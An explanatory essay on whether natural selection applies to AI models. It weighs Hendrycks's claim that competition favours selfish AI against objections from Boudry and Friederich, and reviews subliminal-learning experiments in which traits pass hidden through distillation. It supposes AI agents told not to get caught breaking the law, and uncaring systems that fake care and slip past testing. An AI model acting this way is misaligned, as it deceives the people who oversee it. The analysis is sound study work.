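# Does natural selection apply to AI models that people design, train and deploy?

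## The claim and how to test it

Natural selection is the process by which a trait spreads through a population because individuals that carry it leave more descendants, who tend to inherit it. Charles Darwin set it out in 1859 to explain plants and animals, and others soon applied it to machines. In 1863, as the philosophers Boudry and Friederich recount in *The Selfish Machine?*, the novelist Samuel Butler predicted that machines would one day hold "the real supremacy over the world". Today's narrower debate is about the AI models that companies train, copy and sell, and whether natural selection helps explain which of them become common and how they behave.

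An AI model is essentially a long list of numbers, called weights, that determine how it behaves. During training, a program repeatedly adjusts the weights so that the model's outputs score better against some target. Developers can train a finished model further on new material, which is called fine-tuning, to produce a modified descendant that keeps much of what its parent could do. To deploy a model, a company loads the weights onto its servers and runs as many copies as its customers need and its chips can run. People usually do the copying, either directly or through software they set up.

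### Hendrycks's argument

Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, makes the best-known case that natural selection applies to AI in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023). His argument has two premises. The first is that natural selection may become a dominant force in AI development, because competition between companies and between states weakens the safety measures that would otherwise determine which systems survive. The second is that natural selection tends to produce selfish behaviour. If both are true, the most influential AI systems will probably be selfish, even if some developers build systems that are not.

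In this argument, "selfish" is a technical term for any behaviour that increases an individual's own propagation at the expense of others, whether intentional or not. Hendrycks's example is the lancet liver fluke, a parasite that drives an infected ant up a blade of grass, where a grazing animal will eat it and become the fluke's next host. In the AI version, one company instructs its agent not to get caught breaking the law, while a rival instructs its own never to break the law. The first agent has more options, so it does better on average, and other companies copy it. Hendrycks (2023), in *The Darwinian Argument for Worrying About AI*, gave a more current example, the recommendation algorithms of social media. Platforms keep and refine the algorithms that hold people's attention and drop those that don't, so the addictive ones survive.

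The question of whether natural selection applies to AI models concerns the premise about selection, and one could accept that premise and still doubt that selfishness follows. The premise is that selection is "dominant", which is a much stronger claim than that it is present. Hendrycks supports it mainly with a short list of conditions from evolutionary biology, but those conditions can only establish that selection is present. He partly concedes this when he writes that once AI systems meet the conditions, the risk becomes "a question of degree".

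### Lewontin's conditions

The list goes back to the biologist Richard Lewontin, who reduced Darwin's scheme to three principles in *The Units of Selection* (1970): individuals differ, different variants survive and reproduce at different rates, and parents and offspring correlate in how much they contribute to later generations. A population evolves as long as all three hold. Lewontin didn't specify a mechanism of inheritance, so inheritance can be cultural or genetic. He also didn't require scarcity. Two strains of bacteria with more broth than they can use still undergo selection if one divides faster than the other.

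*Conditions for Evolution by Natural Selection* (Godfrey-Smith 2007) showed that the third principle is slightly wrong, because the trait has to be heritable but fitness does not. Suppose tall people have more children and height runs in families. The next generation will be taller even if height then stops affecting how many children people have. Lewontin's later wording corrects this and gives the three conditions most people now use: variation, heredity and differential fitness. Heredity means that later individuals resemble the earlier ones they derive from more than they resemble the rest. Fitness is how much an individual or variant contributes to the next generation, whatever the cause.

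Hendrycks keeps the three conditions but defines them more loosely. Variation means that individuals differ in "characteristics, parameters, or traits". Heredity, which he calls retention, means that future iterations "tend to resemble previous iterations". Differential fitness means that variants have "different propagation rates". He deliberately leaves out offspring, because he holds that retention needs similarity between successive versions but not reproduction. This makes the conditions easy to meet, and by the same definitions he counts legal systems, car designs and musical genres among the things that evolve.

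An appendix to the same paper gives a stricter version, adapted from Godfrey-Smith. For a trait Z to evolve by natural selection in a population with discrete generations, it is sufficient that:

1. the population varies in Z;
2. Z covaries with the quantity of information that individuals leave behind, and Z is partly the cause of this;
3. the variation can persist into the next generation "without developmental bias".

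Two quantities covary when individuals that are high in one tend to be high (or low) in the other. The causal clause excludes covariance that arises by chance or because a trait happens to accompany the one being selected. Suppose customers choose a model because it is cheap, and the model happens to overuse semicolons. Semicolons will spread, even though selection acted on the price.

The clause about bias deals with a different problem, which Godfrey-Smith illustrates with an example from the philosopher Robert Brandon. In a population of twelve people who differ in wealth, two of the four richest have two children each, two of the four poorest have none, and everyone else has one. Wealth is strongly heritable (0.74, where 1 would mean that each extra unit of a parent's wealth predicts a full extra unit in the child's). Under the simple conditions, the population should get richer, but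 it stays exactly as it was because some children end up just enough poorer than their parents to cancel the effect of the richest having more children.

Hendrycks changed two phrases in Godfrey-Smith's list. He replaced the number of offspring, which can be counted, with "quantity of information". Researchers have no agreed way to measure how much of its information a language model leaves in its successors. He also replaced "directional bias", which means a systematic tendency for offspring to differ from their parents in one direction, with "developmental bias". The clause on directional bias poses a problem for the AI case, because developers constantly push each new version in a chosen direction. Overlapping generations add a further complication, because old models stay in service beside new ones.

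Even if AI models fail the strict list, Hendrycks could still be right. Godfrey-Smith offers these conditions as a recipe, meaning that change will follow if they are all met. He has a separate, more permissive summary for deciding whether a given change was natural selection. It defines evolution by natural selection as change in a population due to variation that offspring inherit and that causes different rates of reproduction. On this definition, a population can undergo selection while something else pushes it in the opposite direction.

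### The Price equation, with an example

To separate the two pushes, biologists use an identity named after George Price. In the form Godfrey-Smith gives, it reads:

ΔZ̄ = Cov(w, Z) + E_w(ΔZ)

The left side is the change in the trait's average value from one generation to the next. The first term on the right, the selection term, is the covariance between the trait and relative fitness w, which is an individual's fitness divided by the population's mean fitness. The second, the transmission term, is the average difference in the trait between descendants and the individuals they came from, with more prolific individuals counting for more.

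In an invented example, a company runs three variants of a chatbot that differ in how much they flatter users, on a scale from 0 to 1. Users like flattery, so in the next period the company doubles the number of copies of the most flattering variant and keeps the numbers of the other two the same. It also retrains all three variants, which lowers each score by 0.1.

| Variant | Share before | Flattery score | Fitness | Share after | Score after retraining |
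|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 0.2 | 1 | 0.417 | 0.1 |
| B | 0.3 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.250 | 0.4 |
| C | 0.2 | 0.8 | 2 | 0.333 | 0.7 |

The average flattery score starts at 0.41. Mean fitness is 1.2, which gives the new shares in the table. Without retraining, the average would rise to 0.475, so the selection term is +0.065. Retraining contributes a transmission term of −0.1, so the total change is −0.035 and the average ends at 0.375. Someone who looked only at the averages would wrongly conclude that there was no selection for flattery. If the developer skipped retraining next time, that selection would raise the average.

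In *Selection, adaptation, inheritance and design in human culture*, Nettle (2020) simulated the same thing with songs. In each generation, a thousand singers each learned from five singers in the previous generation, and complicated songs attracted more learners. The learners forgot details and filled the gaps with something more predictable. Over twenty generations the songs grew steadily simpler, although selection favoured complexity throughout. Nettle argues that one can usually ignore the transmission term in biology, because DNA is copied accurately whatever its content, but not when minds do the transmitting. AI models presumably differ even more from the biological case, because developers retrain them on purpose.

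The Price equation is a mathematical identity. It holds for any two sets of things with a trait and links between them, even when the selection term is zero, and as Nettle stresses, it predicts nothing about the next generation. Hendrycks writes that the equation formally justifies each of the three conditions, but its generality shows only that it can be applied to AI models. Whether the selection term for those models differs from zero is an empirical question.

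It also doesn't identify causes. Nettle counts any non-zero covariance between trait and fitness as selection. Godfrey-Smith disagrees, and I think his stricter reading has to be the right one for AI. If variant C had doubled because it ran on cheaper chips, the selection term would still be +0.065, even though flattery hadn't caused the doubling.

The split between the two terms is also partly a convention. Suppose the company corrects only C, the popular one, by 0.3. The average again ends at 0.375, and the equation above again gives +0.065 and −0.1. An equally valid version, which the philosopher Samir Okasha prefers, compares fitness with the descendants' scores and gives +0.025 and −0.06. Godfrey-Smith sees no principled reason to favour either version. When developers aim their corrections at whatever is spreading fastest, there may be no single answer to how much of the change was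 selection.

### Minimal and paradigmatic cases

Populations can also meet Lewontin's conditions to very different degrees. In his 2009 book *Darwinian Populations and Natural Selection*, Godfrey-Smith proposed placing them on a scale from minimal cases, which barely meet the conditions, to paradigmatic cases, which evolve much as wild organisms do and can build up new and useful structures over time. *Peter Godfrey-Smith, Darwinian Populations and Natural Selection* (O'Connor, 2012) lists five dimensions on which minimal and paradigmatic cases differ. A symposium on the book, also titled *Darwinian Populations and Natural Selection* (Dennett, Sterelny and colleagues, 2011), discusses what happens at the low end of several of these dimensions.

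| Dimension | At the high end | At the low end |
|---|---|---|
| Fidelity of heredity | Offspring closely resemble their parents | Copying errors destroy adaptations faster than they accumulate |
| Abundance of variation | Many differences for selection to act on | Little for selection to act on |
| Competitive interaction | One individual's success reduces another's | Individuals reproduce without affecting one another |
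| Continuity of the fitness landscape | Small changes in a trait make small changes in fitness | Populations get stuck on poor designs |
| Dependence on intrinsic character | Success comes from an individual's own features | Success comes from luck or location |

The cells of a human body are a population that ranks low on this scale. They vary, divide and pass on their genes, but whether a cell's line outlives the body depends mostly on whether the cell is in the ovaries or testes, and hardly at all on its own qualities. Boudry and Friederich add the example of computer viruses, most of which copy themselves without any source of mutation. They also add two dimensions that are particularly relevant to AI: how much passes between lineages instead of from parent to offspring, and how far intelligent agents direct the process. They consider the second the most important dimension of all.

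Nobody can calculate a score for AI models on this scale. O'Connor points out that a fitness landscape that is half flat and half jagged could have the same average as one that is moderately bumpy throughout, though populations would evolve quite differently on the two. Godfrey-Smith calls the scheme a heuristic device and is content with ratings of "high" and "low". Those ratings are enough here, because this report uses the scheme to guard against assuming that AI models will evolve like wild animals if they meet the minimal conditions.

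Boudry and Friederich accuse Hendrycks of conflating different definitions of natural selection. His evidence that selection breeds selfishness includes lions that kill other males' cubs and cuckoos that trick other birds into raising their young. These are paradigmatic cases of natural selection, so the lesson applies to AI models only if they resemble such animals in the relevant respects. Variation, heredity and fitness differences are not enough to show that they do. Hendrycks has a partial reply, because he argues separately that selection on AI will be intense, with fast adaptation, many agents and stiff competition. But adaptation could be fast and involve many agents while people steer nearly all of it.

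### Naming the population and the trait

These checks all require first deciding what counts as an individual. Godfrey-Smith illustrates the difficulty with a grove of quaking aspens, an example O'Connor repeats. Each "tree" grows from a root system it shares with all the others, so the grove could be counted as one individual or as hundreds. Much the same question arises for a chatbot that runs as ten thousand copies of the same weights.

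At least four things could count as the individual: a running instance, a released model, a whole model family, or an agent together with its prompts and stored memory. Lewontin's principles allow any of them, since he applied the same reasoning to molecules, cells, organisms and species. But the choice changes the answer. Suppose a company retires three unpopular models and moves their customers to the remaining models, in a year when nobody derives a new model from an existing one. If released models are the individuals, the population has changed without any reproduction. Godfrey-Smith calls this culling, and holds that culling alone is not evolution by natural selection. If running instances are the individuals, there was a great deal of copying that year, and selection may well have been at work.

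*The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (Lo and Zhao, November 2026) presents a mathematical model in which the population is made up of instances. An instance is a fixed amount of computing power, enough to run one copy of a reference model. A larger model counts as several instances, so population size measures computing power, not the number of models in service. Instances with the same heritable policy form a lineage, and one cycle of training and deployment is a generation.

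Their central result depends on this choice. Each instance in the model either spends some of its resources on helping people or puts everything into replication. Occasionally a failure hits a whole lineage at once, and people preferentially restore the instances that helped. Selection can therefore favour a lineage in which some instances help and others only replicate, because the helpful ones make the lineage more likely to survive a failure. Mixing spreads the risk in this way only if instances act independently. When all the instances of a lineage act as one, the best policy is almost always for all of them to help or for none to. Lo and Zhao note that whether independence holds "depends on what counts as an individual".

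The members of a Darwinian population may also have to affect one another's fitness, as *The relativity of Darwinian populations and the ecology of endosymbiosis* requires. Lewontin's bacteria, which have more broth than they need, would fail that requirement, so it is probably better to treat interaction as a matter of degree, as Godfrey-Smith does. The requirement is still a useful check on talk of "the AI population". Two chatbots that compete for the same customers and chips plainly belong to the same population, but a chatbot and a hospital's X-ray classifier may not.

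The claim also has to specify a trait, because heredity can be strong for one trait and weak for another. A fine-tuned model may keep its parent's ability to write French but lose its politeness. An agent's habits may lie in its prompts, in which case they can spread from one model to another without anyone copying the weights.

The unit, once chosen, has to stay the same for all three conditions. Hendrycks's examples use different units. For variation, he points to agents that users have adapted to different tasks; for retention, to architectures and datasets that developers reuse; and for fitness, to products that sell well and attract imitators. Each example is plausible, and there may be a single unit that meets all three conditions. But at most, these examples show three populations that each meet one condition, which is not enough for natural selection in any of them.

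## Checking for variation and heredity

Variation is easy to find among AI models. Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025), in *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, counted 1.86 million models on Hugging Face, the largest public repository, and those models differ in task, language and licence, among other things. Released models are a better population to check than running copies of one chatbot, because they differ in their weights, while the copies can differ only in their prompts, stored memory and tools.

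Kruijssen (2026) writes in *Flawed in Nature, Perfect through Evolution* that heritable variation "is not naturally present in modern AI systems". This is a claim about what training does, though it seems to deny all of the above. A single model cannot produce variants of itself, and many models trained towards the same target on the same data grow more alike. Selection also makes living populations more uniform, but mutation and sex keep restoring the differences. Kruijssen proposes adding random mutations to the models' coefficients and letting them accumulate. This only makes predictions worse in an unchanging environment, but when conditions jump unpredictably, some mutant is likely to suit the new ones already. In simulations on simple regression problems, the mutated group supplied the best model after about 80% of the changes.

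Released models still vary despite all this, because companies train on different data towards different targets. But it does mean that somebody has to keep supplying the variation. Boudry and Friederich object that Hendrycks doesn't make its source clear. In living cells the source is mostly copying error, which proofreading and repair limit to at most about one mutation per ten billion base pairs copied. In AI it could be copying error or deliberate changes by designers, and the changes could be small or very large. At present designers clearly supply nearly all of the variation. Boudry and Friederich concede that the source doesn't matter for the minimal test, since Lewontin's conditions don't specify where variation comes from.

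### Weights and genes

Heredity is harder to establish than variation, and one objection is that AI models have nothing that corresponds to it. An animal receives its genes from its parents almost unchanged and keeps them for life. Training, however, changes a model's weights, and a company that trains a new model from scratch starts with random weights, so the new model may contain none of its predecessor's weights.

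Hendrycks's version of heredity requires only that generations resemble each other. He replies that people pass on ideas without chromosomes or exact copying, and concludes that AI meets the heredity condition as long as each generation arises by "copying, learning from, or being influenced by earlier generations in any way".

This is a good answer to the objection that heredity requires genes, but "in any way" is too broad. For selection to work, a model's successors must resemble it more than they resemble its rivals. Suppose every developer trained its next model on the same web pages with the same recipe. The new models would resemble the old ones, since they would also write fluent English and know many of the same facts. But a popular model's successors would resemble it no more than they resembled its failed rivals, so its popularity would not affect what the next generation was like.

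The flattery example from the previous section shows how much heritability matters. Heritability here is the share of a parent's distance from the average that its descendants keep. The average score starts at 0.41, and the company doubles the number of copies of C, the most flattering of the three chatbots, this time without any retraining.

| | Share of new population | Score with full heritability | With half | With none |
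|---|---|---|---|---|
| Descendants of A | 0.417 | 0.2 | 0.305 | 0.41 |
| Descendants of B | 0.250 | 0.5 | 0.455 | 0.41 |
| Descendants of C | 0.333 | 0.8 | 0.605 | 0.41 |
| New average | | 0.475 | 0.4425 | 0.41 |
| Change in average | | +0.065 | +0.0325 | 0 |

Users like flattery equally in every case, and C always gets twice as many copies. With no heritability, that preference doesn't change the next generation, however strong it is. Animal breeders use the same rule when they calculate the response to selection as the heritability multiplied by how far the selected parents are from the average. For AI, we therefore need to know how heritable a given trait is, which depends on how the trait passes from one model to the next.

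### Copying, fine-tuning and merging

An exact copy of a model has the same weights, and therefore every trait the weights determine. Heritability is as high as it could be, but copying alone creates no new variation. It also doesn't transmit anything stored outside the weights, such as an agent's instructions or its notes on past work.

Fine-tuning adjusts the parent's weights. A common version called LoRA, which takes less compute, instead leaves those weights unchanged and trains a small add-on, so the descendant contains the whole parent model. Merging combines the weights of two or more models into one. Laufer and colleagues compare merging to sexual reproduction, but they found it much rarer than the other ways of deriving a model and left it out of their analysis of resemblance.

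The researchers have large-scale data on fine-tuning. Uploaders to Hugging Face can tag a model with the name of its parent, which allowed the researchers to draw family trees. IBM's granite-3.1, for example, has 146 recorded descendants in a tree of five generations. Only two of its eighteen direct children, both fine-tuned models, have descendants of their own. The researchers then sampled pairs of related models from across the site and measured how much the wording of their metadata overlapped. A model's metadata is a short structured record of its task, licence, languages and so on. They did the same with model cards, the documentation pages that accompany most models.

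Related models were more alike than random pairs, as heredity requires. But siblings resembled each other more than they resembled their parent. Random copying errors would make siblings differ more from each other than from their parent, because each would change in its own direction. Fine-tuned models must therefore tend to change in the same direction. Individual traits also tended to change in consistent directions. A child's licence differed from its parent's in 15% of about 320,000 cases, and its task in 23%. Licences usually changed from restrictive or commercial terms to permissive ones, and 84% of the changes fitted a single ordering of licences. For tasks, 95% of the changes fitted a single ordering. Models also drifted towards supporting only English.

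The study shows less about the models themselves than the number of models suggests. The uploader chooses a model's licence, sometimes apparently in breach of the parent's terms, and the weights don't determine it. Siblings may also share a tag naming their common parent, which the parent lacks, and this could make them look more alike than they are. The trees contain only recorded relationships, so two sizes of the same company's model can count as unrelated. The study is good evidence that related models have similar descriptions and that these descriptions change in a consistent direction, but it doesn't measure whether the same is true of the models' behaviour.

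### Distillation

Distillation, in which a developer trains a student model on a teacher model's outputs, passes on behaviour without copying weights. Experiments on what Cloud and colleagues named "subliminal learning" have found that the student can pick up traits beyond what the outputs display, such as a way of setting out a proof.

*Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the procedure. The experimenters instruct a teacher model to love an animal, such as wolves, and have it continue lists of three-digit numbers. They discard any output that contains anything except numbers, then fine-tune a fresh copy of the same model, the student, on what remains. They then ask the student about its favourite animal. In one of their tests, on Alibaba's Qwen model, the share of answers mentioning wolves rose from 8.9% to 50.4%.

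The effect is easy to lose. In the same test, removing the standard opening instruction used during fine-tuning lowered the figure to 12.9%. Using an add-on that was too small or too large, or training all the weights instead, also weakened or eliminated the transfer. Nief and colleagues conclude that this is "an unstable channel for behavioral transmission".

Some traits don't pass from teacher to student. In *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) found that an instruction to love an animal shifts the teacher's internal activity in a roughly constant direction, and that the student acquires a similar shift. When they removed that direction from the teacher while it generated numbers, the student acquired almost none of the preference. In Qwen, they found no direction that worked for raccoons, rabbits, giraffes or frogs, and the students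 didn't acquire those preferences. Blank and colleagues also argue that different models represent the same concept differently, which would explain why earlier experimenters saw little transfer between unrelated models.

That last point matters most for heredity, and Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) tested it directly in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*. They used small open models and varied how closely the teacher and student were related. For each pairing, they counted the students whose preference ended up stronger than that of every control student. The control students had trained on numbers from a model without the preference.

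| Relation of teacher and student | Students above every control | Median gain among those students (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Same starting weights, different order of training data | 47% | 6.0 |
| Different starting weights and data order | 19% | 0.8 |
| Different architecture | 14% | 2.5 |

Even the lowest of these shares is well above chance, so unrelated models can inherit from each other, though weakly. Tang and colleagues also got transfer when they trained all the weights, which contradicts Nief and colleagues. Judging by the table alone, this looks like heredity in the relevant sense, because students follow a teacher much more closely when the two share an origin.

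But related teachers and students had no consistent advantage in a richer kind of distillation, where the student writes text and the teacher supplies its probabilities for every possible next word-piece. In 13 of 30 pairings, a teacher from a different model passed on more of the preference than a teacher derived from the student's own base model. Developers commonly use this kind of distillation to train small models from large ones, so shared ancestry may matter little in practice.

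Inheritance can be imprecise as well as weak. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026), which covers thirty cities, thirty animals and thirty colours, reports that student models often gained more in a preference related to the teacher's than in the teacher's own. Related preferences were for cities in the same region, animals of the same kind or colours of similar hue.

 The blurring follows families of traits: cities in the same region, animals of the same kind, colours of similar hue.

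These findings cover preferences for animals, cities, trees and colours, mostly in small models, and other traits may behave differently. Still, a developer who has read all the training data may not know every trait the student model will inherit from it.

### Models trained from scratch, and text

A company that trains a model from scratch can still reuse an architecture, a dataset or a training environment, which Hendrycks counts as retention. Such a recipe can strongly influence some traits, such as how much a model costs to run. But if rivals use the same published recipe, their models will be alike too, and the resemblance will no longer depend on descent from a particular parent. A company's private data and methods are a better candidate for heredity because they link its new model to its own earlier ones.

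Models also pick up traits from one another through text. People post chatbots' answers online, and answers from many companies' models end up together in the training data of later models, which blends their traits. Suppose new chatbots learned how much to flatter from a pool of text to which A, B and C had contributed in proportion to their new numbers. Every new chatbot would score about 0.475. Selection would have moved the average by the full 0.065, but blending would have removed the variation, so selection couldn't move the average again unless somebody introduced new differences.

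### Borrowing across lineages

In biology, horizontal transmission is the passing of a trait between lineages rather than from parent to offspring. Boudry and Friederich expect a lot of it in AI, since companies copy each other's ideas and some publish their models openly. They argue that natural selection "loses traction" as lineages mix.

In September 2026, the American and Chinese governments disagreed over this kind of borrowing. Three American security agencies, the NSA, CISA and FBI, issued a joint advisory accusing DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of extracting billions of tokens (word-pieces) from versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok since at least late 2024. According to the agencies, the companies tried to take the best capabilities of each American model, and DeepSeek used what it gathered to train its V3 and R1 models. China's commerce ministry called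 the accusations groundless. It described distillation as a common and neutral technique that American companies also use, according to *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (Chen and Li, 2026) in the state-run *Global Times*. The American agencies also accept that distillation is a legitimate research method.

The two governments disagree about the scale and the ethics, but neither disputes that models can acquire abilities from a competitor's models. If the agencies are right, DeepSeek's R1 descends from several American model families as well as DeepSeek's own. The volume of text doesn't establish how much R1 inherited. Someone would have to show that R1 resembles the models it drew on more than it resembles comparable models it didn't draw on.

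Borrowing also makes it harder to say which model descends from which. Suppose A's developer trains A's successor on C's answers, and the flattery score rises from 0.2 in A to 0.8 in the successor. If a model's parents are only the models whose weights it inherits, the rise is a change in transmission within A's line. If they also include models whose answers it was trained on, C has gained a descendant, and the rise counts as selection for flattery. Hendrycks treats imitation as retention, so he would have to count C as a parent. Either definition is defensible, but anyone measuring selection has to choose one and use it consistently.

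Selection can work even when lineages are tangled, so Boudry and Friederich go too far if they mean that it can't. They point out themselves that bacteria routinely exchange genes across lineages, and bacteria still evolve resistance to antibiotics. But borrowing does mean that a trait's success need not depend on the success of the line it came from. For example, flattery could spread to every company's chatbots while C's own descendants died out.

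### Redesign and learned traits

Boudry and Friederich also worry that engineers can replace a whole design at once, whereas evolution in the wild mostly proceeds by small modifications. Hendrycks answers that rapid development doesn't undermine retention, because many iterations fit into a short time and each still resembles the one before. That answer works for a year of frequent small updates, but not for a single step that discards most of what came before, since there are then no intermediate versions that each resemble the last.

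More often, developers keep a model and change it in a chosen direction, and the Hugging Face siblings suggest that such changes are common. These changes may well violate the condition on bias in Hendrycks's stricter list, but the conditions on that list are sufficient, not necessary, so selection can still occur.

Directed change weakens heredity if it erases the differences between lines, but not if it shifts every line by the same amount. If retraining lowers every chatbot's flattery score by 0.1, C's descendants still flatter more than A's by the same margin, and heritability remains complete. If the developer lowers only C's score, by 0.3, heritability falls to about 0.57 because C's descendants now score the same as B's.

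Training also lets AI models inherit traits in a way that organisms generally don't. In Darwinian inheritance, individuals pass on what they were born with. In Lamarckian inheritance, they also pass on what they acquired during life. A blacksmith's children don't inherit the muscles he built at work, but a fine-tuned model starts with everything its parent learned in training, because that learning is stored in the weights. What a chatbot picks up in a conversation usually disappears unless the system stores it or the developer trains on the transcript.

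Lo and Zhao (2026), in *Adapting the Process of Adaptation*, compare the two kinds of inheritance mathematically. In each generation of their model, individuals choose between two actions. One action succeeds with probability p and the other with probability 1 − p, and only those who chose the successful action reproduce, leaving m offspring each. If a fraction f of a lineage chooses the first action, the lineage's expected growth, in logarithms, is

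log m + p log f + (1 − p) log(1 − f).

This is greatest when f equals p, because a lineage that always made the same choice would sooner or later be wiped out.

If p = 0.7 and nearly everyone has f = 0.5, those individuals lose about 0.082 of log growth per generation compared with a lineage that has the best value, f = 0.7. Under Darwinian inheritance f is fixed, so the population can improve only as better lineages outgrow the rest. If one individual in a thousand starts with f = 0.7, that lineage needs about 84 generations on average to make up half the population. If only one in a million starts with it, the lineage needs about 168 generations, and if nobody does, the population never reaches f = 0.7. Under Lamarckian inheritance nobody has to start with f = 0.7, because individuals can pass on what they learn. If each generation learned enough to close half the remaining gap, f would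 rise from 0.5 to 0.6, 0.65 and then 0.675, and after three generations about 98% of the loss would be gone.

Lo and Zhao prove that Lamarckian adaptation is faster in general, provided that learning is effective enough. This weakens Hendrycks's argument that anyone who thinks selection on AI will be weak must also argue that adaptation will be slow. In the Lamarckian case, the population adapted within three generations without any lineage outgrowing another. AI models could likewise change quickly because developers train them and pass on the results, with selection contributing little.

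## Checking for selection when people do the choosing

The third condition, differential fitness, requires some AI models to contribute more to the next generation than others. Differences in popularity can look like differences in fitness, since some models become popular while others disappear within a year, but a customer who pays for a chatbot doesn't produce another one by doing so.

Hendrycks defines an AI system's fitness as its "degree of propagation" and treats products that sell well as fit. Propagation could mean several things:

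| Possible measure | How it can mislead |
|---|---|
| Copies running | A more efficient model needs fewer copies to serve the same customers |
| Users | New users may share copies that are already running |
| Models derived from it | If a company keeps the weights private, nobody else can fine-tune them |
| Influence on successors | Hard to trace when models train on one another's answers |

The right measure depends on what counts as an individual. For running instances, it is the number of further copies, and for released models, it is the number of later models that inherit something from them.

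Hendrycks's own example of web browsers shows why sales are a poor measure of reproduction. Microsoft made Internet Explorer hard to avoid, because some websites required it and users couldn't remove it. The company later moved to Edge, which uses the same underlying technology as Google's Chrome. Counting Microsoft's customers would suggest that one line of browsers continued, but tracing the code would show that Internet Explorer's line ended and Chrome gained a descendant. A sale can pay for reproduction, but it doesn't count as reproduction itself, because the company may spend the money on something else.

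### Dogs and their breeders

Most differences in fitness among AI models arise because developers choose which models to train, release and retire, and customers choose which to use. The simplest objection to Hendrycks is that deliberate choice isn't natural selection. Boudry and Friederich make a subtler objection. They accept that breeding meets Lewontin's conditions, which require variants to reproduce at different rates, for whatever reason. Darwin began *On the Origin of Species* with human breeders before turning to nature.

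Their objection is that the three conditions alone don't determine which traits result. Breeders have selected many kinds of dog for meekness and obedience, and people kill dogs that attack humans, or at least keep them from breeding. Dogs vary in temperament, puppies inherit some of it, and it affects how many puppies a dog has. All three conditions hold, yet these dogs are the opposite of selfish. Other breeders wanted aggressive dogs and got them, so the outcome depends on what the breeders want.

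Boudry and Friederich therefore accuse Hendrycks of conflating two senses of "natural selection". He uses a broad sense that includes breeding to show that AI qualifies, but relies on a narrow sense, blind selection with nobody in charge, to predict that AI will be selfish. They regard the choice between the two senses as a matter of wording, as long as nobody switches in the middle of an argument.

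Hendrycks might reply that meek dogs are selfish in his technical sense. He often takes an information-centred view, on which even a worker bee that dies defending its hive is selfish, because it helps copies of its own information survive. By that standard a cocker spaniel's genes are selfish too, since floppy ears induce people to breed more spaniels. Boudry and Friederich allow this usage but find it unnecessary, because people's taste for floppy ears already explains the ears. The reply would also undermine Hendrycks's conclusion, because if spaniels count as selfish, a world full of selfish AI isn't obviously dangerous.

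Behavior can also help an agent propagate without being meant to. Parents look after their children out of real concern, and this spreads their genes. If people prefer to keep and copy AI systems that seem to care about them, a system that really did care would propagate better as a result. An uncaring system could imitate a caring one, but it would have to understand its situation and keep up the act, and developers might weed it out before it could. An unscrupulous system also wouldn't necessarily have more options, contrary to what Hendrycks supposes, because a system that cares about people needn't follow rigid rules and might break a promise to prevent a serious harm.

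Boudry and Friederich acknowledge that domestication doesn't make AI safe. An army could select weapons for lethality while keeping complete control over which designs it reproduced. Dog breeders produced the American Bully XL, which can endanger even its owners.

### Competition among developers

Hendrycks replied to this kind of objection in an appendix to his paper, before Boudry and Friederich published their version of it. He argues that people who select AI systems are rarely free to select what they want. A company picks whatever keeps it competitive, so he sees little point in distinguishing its choices from natural selection. If one developer removes selfish traits and its system performs worse as a result, another can build the more selfish and fitter system. And once people depend on a system, it may be too late to select against it, just as nobody could now shut down the internet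 and redesign it to be secure.

This is a good argument that developers' intentions may have little effect. It doesn't show which traits will spread, because competition favors whatever traits buyers prefer. Breeders who compete to sell guide dogs, for example, have good reason to make them more obedient. Hendrycks's conclusion follows only if buyers reward harmful traits or fail to notice them.

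Boudry and Friederich describe two industries that grew safer despite competition. Airlines compete partly on their safety records, and a lapse can ruin them. The Lockerbie bombing of 1988 exposed security failures at Pan Am, and the legal settlements contributed to its bankruptcy. In nuclear power, safety standards rose, although early critics had predicted that the race to deploy cheap reactors would erode them. Nuclear power now causes very few deaths for the energy it produces.

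The airline and nuclear cases support different conclusions. Airline passengers want to survive the flight, and crashes are widely reported, so customers select for safety. In his own post about the paper, Boudry credits nuclear power's safety mainly to the public's fear of radiation, which led to strict regulation. Regulation restrains competition from outside, which Hendrycks also recommends. A flattering chatbot differs from both cases because its users may enjoy the trait that harms them.

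Boudry and Friederich acknowledge that AI is harder to regulate than a nuclear reactor, because engineers can list the ways a reactor might fail, such as a loss of coolant, but a general-purpose AI can fail in too many ways to list. But they argue that a system with many uses also faces many tests and rules, all set by people, and that none of these favours selfishness in particular. In his post, Boudry makes a similar argument about rivalry between states. He says that even a hostile government wants powerful AI that obeys it, not a system that might turn on its makers.

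AI companies' actions so far fit neither account neatly. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its unilateral commitments to pause. Critics cited this decision in a statement covered by The Next Web in *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (November 2026). We would expect such a decision from Hendrycks's argument, since a company that pauses alone leaves the market to its rivals. But Axios reported the same month, in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release*, that staff at both companies were debating whether to keep future models for internal use. OpenAI said new safety requirements could slow its releases, and Anthropic said it might slow down or hold back.

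Withholding a model from release reduces its fitness only on some measures. An unreleased model could still write code or generate training data for its successor, and so pass on more of its traits than a popular public model does. To select against a dangerous trait, a company would also have to stop using models with that trait to build others.

### What the selectors can't see

People can select only on what they observe. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) argue in *Reply to Boudry* that breeding can go wrong for this reason even when people control it. Evaluators of complex AI will have to judge it by its outward behaviour (its phenotype), which limits how well they can test for rare catastrophic failures. Unlike Hendrycks's appendix, this is a direct answer to the domestication argument. In *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, Boudry himself equates domestication with what Müller, Steels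 and Szathmáry call the breeder scenario, in which people set the criteria and control reproduction.

Suppose a model fails disastrously in one conversation in a million, and testers try 10,000 conversations. They have about a 1% chance of seeing the failure even once. Customers who then hold a billion conversations with the model should expect about a thousand failures.

In *What Does AI Want?*, Boudry grants that judging AI by its behaviour is "not without risk", but points out that breeders always worked this way, selecting dogs for thousands of years without knowing anything about genetics. This precedent is only partly reassuring, because breeders sometimes got unexpected and harmful results, such as potato varieties that turned poisonous, an example Boudry and Friederich give. A faulty model can also be a bigger problem than a bad puppy, because a company may run thousands of copies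 with the same hidden fault.

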